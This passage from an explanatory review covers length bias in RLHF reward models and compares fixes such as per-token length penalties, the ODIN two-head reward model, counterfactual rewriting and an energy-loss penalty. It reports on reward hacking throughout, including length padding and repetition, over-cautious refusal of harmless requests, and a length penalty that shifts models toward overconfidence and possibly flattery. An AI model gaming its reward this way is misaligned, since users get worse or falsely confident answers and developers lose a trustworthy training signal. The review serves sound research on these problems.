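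The reward models' confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so they learned little from them. The preferred response was usually the longer one when the models were confidently right and the shorter one when they were confidently wrong. A small set of easy pairs in which the longer response is preferred therefore seems to have a disproportionate influence on what the reward model learns.

Balancing the number of pairs doesn't make them equally easy to learn from. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which people preferred the longer response and 100 in which they preferred the shorter one. In 60 of the first group, the preferred response gives a concrete example and the other doesn't. In the second group, people had many unrelated reasons for their choices. The reward model can learn to value examples much more easily than it can learn all those other reasons. If examples usually make a response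 longer, the model's scores will rise with length even though the data are balanced.

Accuracy improved only slightly when Singhal and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter reward models with 13-billion-parameter ones, although more capable reward models might learn the harder distinctions.

### Charging for each token

A more direct remedy is to subtract an amount for length from the reward. Singhal and colleagues used

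$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1-\frac{T}{N}\right)\sigma_R$$

where $T$ is the response's length, $N$ is roughly the SFT model's average length and $\sigma_R$ is a running average of the standard deviation of the scores in a batch. Each token costs $\sigma_R/N$ points, whatever the token is.

The exact solution to the penalized objective shows how this differs from raising β. Suppose the score is $sT + c(y)$, where $s$ is the reward slope and $c(y)$ covers everything about the response other than its length. With a charge of α points per token, the optimal policy is proportional to

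$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{(s-\alpha)T/\beta}\; e^{c(y)/\beta}$$

If α equals $s$, the factor for length disappears while the factor for content stays the same. Raising β weakens both factors.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a correct explanation worth half a point, with the same slope and a spread of 50 tokens. It assumes including the explanation doesn't change a response's length.

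| β | Charge per token | Tokens added | Answers with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | None | 110 | 94% |
| 1.35 | None | 10 | 27% |
| 0.12 | 0.0049 | 10 | 94% |

The charge limits growth as much as the much larger β does, without reducing the gain in correct explanations.

The per-token length penalty has to be close to the slope of reward against length, though, because the KL penalty does little to correct an error in either direction. If the length penalty is too high, responses become too short. In this example, an error of 0.001 points per token changes the average length by 21 tokens at β = 0.12 and by 63 tokens at β = 0.04.

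On RLCD, the length penalty worked much as the calculation suggests. Responses averaged 72 tokens with the length penalty and 97 when Singhal and colleagues tripled β, and both models reached a reward-model score of 5.20. Responses were 13 tokens longer than the SFT model's with the length penalty and 38 tokens longer with the stronger KL penalty. These are single runs, but they allow a comparison at equal scores, which the WebGPT results do not. The two models also had nearly the same win rates against standard PPO, 44 and 43 percent.

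On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training with the length penalty. Variants such as a penalty that starts only above a threshold failed in similar ways, and stricter versions generally made convergence harder. On WebGPT, only 2 percent of the standard gain came from anything other than length, so PPO may have had little else to learn. That can't explain the failure on Stack, where the figure was 53 percent.

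The size of the charge may also have been wrong. To remove the linear relation between score and length, the charge has to equal

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

and $\sigma_R/N$ generally doesn't. As *ODIN* points out, the covariance can also keep changing during training, because the policy's responses change. Chen and colleagues therefore used a constant α that they tuned by hand. For PPO they tried four values from 0.00005 to 0.001, so 100 extra tokens cost between 0.005 and 0.1 points. The charge improved win scores at a given length, but by less than changing the reward model did.

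### A reward model with a separate output for length

The reward model in *ODIN* has two outputs, or heads, that share the same underlying network. One produces a quality score $R_Q$ and the other a length score $R_L$. During reward-model training, their sum has to predict which response people preferred, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. An additional loss separates the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \left|\,\mathrm{corr}(R_Q,T)\,\right| - \mathrm{corr}(R_L,T)$$

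Training pushes this loss toward its minimum of −1, where the quality score's correlation with length is zero and the length score's is one. The length head can then account for the part of people's preferences that length predicts, so the quality head doesn't have to.

A third term penalizes overlap between the two heads' weights, which pushes the heads to use different features of the shared network. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both extra terms, so Chen and colleagues normalize the weights to prevent this. They discard the length head before PPO begins and use only $R_Q$ as the reward.

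The quality score's rank correlation with length was 0.008, compared with 0.422 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. PPO with the quality score as its reward got better win scores than PPO with the ordinary reward at every average length of 210 tokens or more, even though the ordinary runs used reward clipping, length penalties and a larger search over settings.

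Chen and colleagues also asked eight college students to compare the best models from the two-head method against the best from PPO with a length penalty. They matched the models at three average response lengths between about 220 and 265 tokens. The students preferred the two-head models at all three, by a wider margin at the longer lengths. In one printed example, the prompt is to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. Both models decline and give the right sum, but the length-penalty model uses 69 tokens, including an offer of further help, while the two-head model uses 18.

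Despite the near-zero correlation, the quality head still appears to have favoured longer responses. People preferred the longer response in 66 percent of the test pairs. The two-head model agreed with them in 82.4 percent of those pairs, but in only 45.4 percent of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that the model scored the longer response higher in about 73 percent of all pairs, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary model.

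The discrepancy probably arises because the correlation pools responses to many prompts. If prompts that call for long answers receive lower scores overall, that can offset a preference for longer answers to the same prompt. Only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt affect the optimal policy.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they tested another correction, which adjusts trained reward models by fitting a curve to scores and response lengths. On one set of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter responses, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five still favoured longer responses.

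### Rewriting responses to change only their length

Another way to separate length from quality is to compare versions of the same answer. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote responses, either changing the length while keeping the meaning or making the content worse while keeping the length.

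They then checked whether a reward model changed its choice when only the length changed. For 47 percent of the pairs, it did so in most of the comparisons, and they classified these pairs as length-biased. For each of these, they added training pairs in which the originally preferred response is rewritten to match the other's length and labeled as the worse one. They also added pairs that train the model to prefer an original response over a less informative one of equal length.

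The new labels depend on the rewriting. If a shortened answer loses information, a change in the reward model's choice might be justified. Kim and colleagues used a separate classifier to check that the meaning was the same, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with PPO and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, which normally measures length in characters. The last column uses AlpacaEval's length correction.

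| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, two-head reward model | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| PPO, new data added to the ordinary reward model | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |
| PPO, reward model trained on the new data alone | 1,072 | 30.7% | 36.1% |

The results for the three corrected reward models are consistent with the prediction that length follows the reward. Responses became about half as long, and the models trained on rewritten responses also won more often.

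The ordinary reward model is an exception, because PPO left average length almost unchanged even though the model's scores rose strongly with length. The policy halved the length of its responses under another reward, so it could presumably have lengthened them too, unless the settings differed between runs. Length may have stayed the same because the SFT responses were already close to the generation cap, or because the score stopped rising at that length. A reward model that scores longer responses higher therefore doesn't always cause length inflation.

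The corrected reward models also did poorly on direct tests. When people had preferred a much shorter response, the ordinary model scored it higher only 25 percent of the time. The two models trained on rewritten responses did so 49 and 51 percent of the time, which removes the bias but is no better than guessing. Their averages on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, were also about 50 percent. It is therefore unclear why the policies improved so much.

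### Penalizing a change inside the model

The energy-loss method of Miao and colleagues is a different remedy because it replaces the KL penalty. The energy of a layer's input or output is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and the energy loss is the input's energy minus the output's. In the final layer, this loss grew during PPO and was especially large in responses that GPT-4 classified as reward hacking. The method subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the difference between the trained model's energy loss and the SFT model's.

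The energy loss is averaged over tokens, so a longer response doesn't automatically get a larger penalty. The penalty can affect length only by discouraging the kind of text that inflates it. The criteria GPT-4 used to identify reward hacking included heavy repetition and large amounts of irrelevant material, and responses that met them nearly disappeared under the new method.

The table gives the method's wins and losses against two versions of PPO, with Llama3-8B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge. The length penalty uses the formula from Singhal and colleagues.

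| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59% / 11% | 51% / 20% | 57% / 18% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69% / 9% | 58% / 16% | 46% / 22% |

On helpfulness prompts, the method also won 61 percent of comparisons against PPO with the two-head reward model and lost 11 percent. These win rates measure overall quality and don't show how much of the improvement came from shorter responses.

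The table also indirectly compares the two older penalties. The length penalty did worse than the KL penalty in conversation and better on summaries, and human judges produced the same ordering on general instructions and summaries. Excess detail is the main fault in a summary, but a conversational model can also exploit the reward by being too cautious and refusing harmless requests, which a length penalty does not prevent. Win rates under the length penalty declined late in training, a decline that the KL penalty had largely prevented. The KL penalty may therefore still be useful against other kinds of reward hacking when something else controls length.

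### When the pressure moves to another bias

Removing the reward for length can lead the policy to exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with a KL penalty and a length penalty of 0, 0.04 or 0.08 points per token, with four runs at each value.

| | No charge | 0.08 points per token |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
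| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the length penalty, so RLHF alone wasn't responsible. Even with the length penalty, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a multiple-choice test would have missed the problem.

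One explanation is that a model can save tokens by dropping expressions of doubt. Lamparth and colleagues also note that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But accuracy could instead have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work through a question, which would hurt open-ended answers more than multiple-choice ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

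A length penalty could also encourage a model to flatter its users by agreeing with them. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. However, the GRPO runs showed no significant change in such behaviour.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always detect substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, in which only the reference model differs. In the first, the correction works. In the second, it improves responses overall but shifts another bias. In the third, it moves the policy onto another bias without improving true quality, and in the fourth, it overcorrects and makes responses worse. To tell these cases apart, developers have to optimize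 against the corrected reward and measure several features of the responses. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all the necessary measurements.

### When a longer answer is better

Some of the length these methods remove is useful. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length can be a legitimate goal because longer answers may be more informative. On RLCD, the models whose responses averaged 72 and 82 tokens each won only 44 percent of comparisons with standard PPO, whose responses averaged 94. The annotators' preference for length may have contributed to this result, but some of the missing text might also have helped readers.

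Judges' verdicts depend partly on their instructions. *ODIN* prompted GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, which encourages long answers, but gave its student judges guidelines that listed brevity as a criterion. Chen and colleagues also suggest that average response lengths below 210 tokens may indicate lower quality, since the original model learned from good demonstrations and averaged 220.

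Responses of similar length can differ greatly in quality. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the policy trained with the two-head reward model wrote answers about as long as the policies trained on rewritten responses did, but its length-controlled win rate was about a third of theirs. Kim and colleagues used their own smaller reimplementation of the two-head model, so its result may not reflect the original method.

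A per-token length penalty applies equally to useful and useless text. At 0.0049 points per token, a 30-token warning about a medicine's side effects lowers the reward by about 0.15 points. If the reward model adds only 0.10 points for the warning, PPO will tend to train the model to leave it out, even if most readers would want to know about the side effects.
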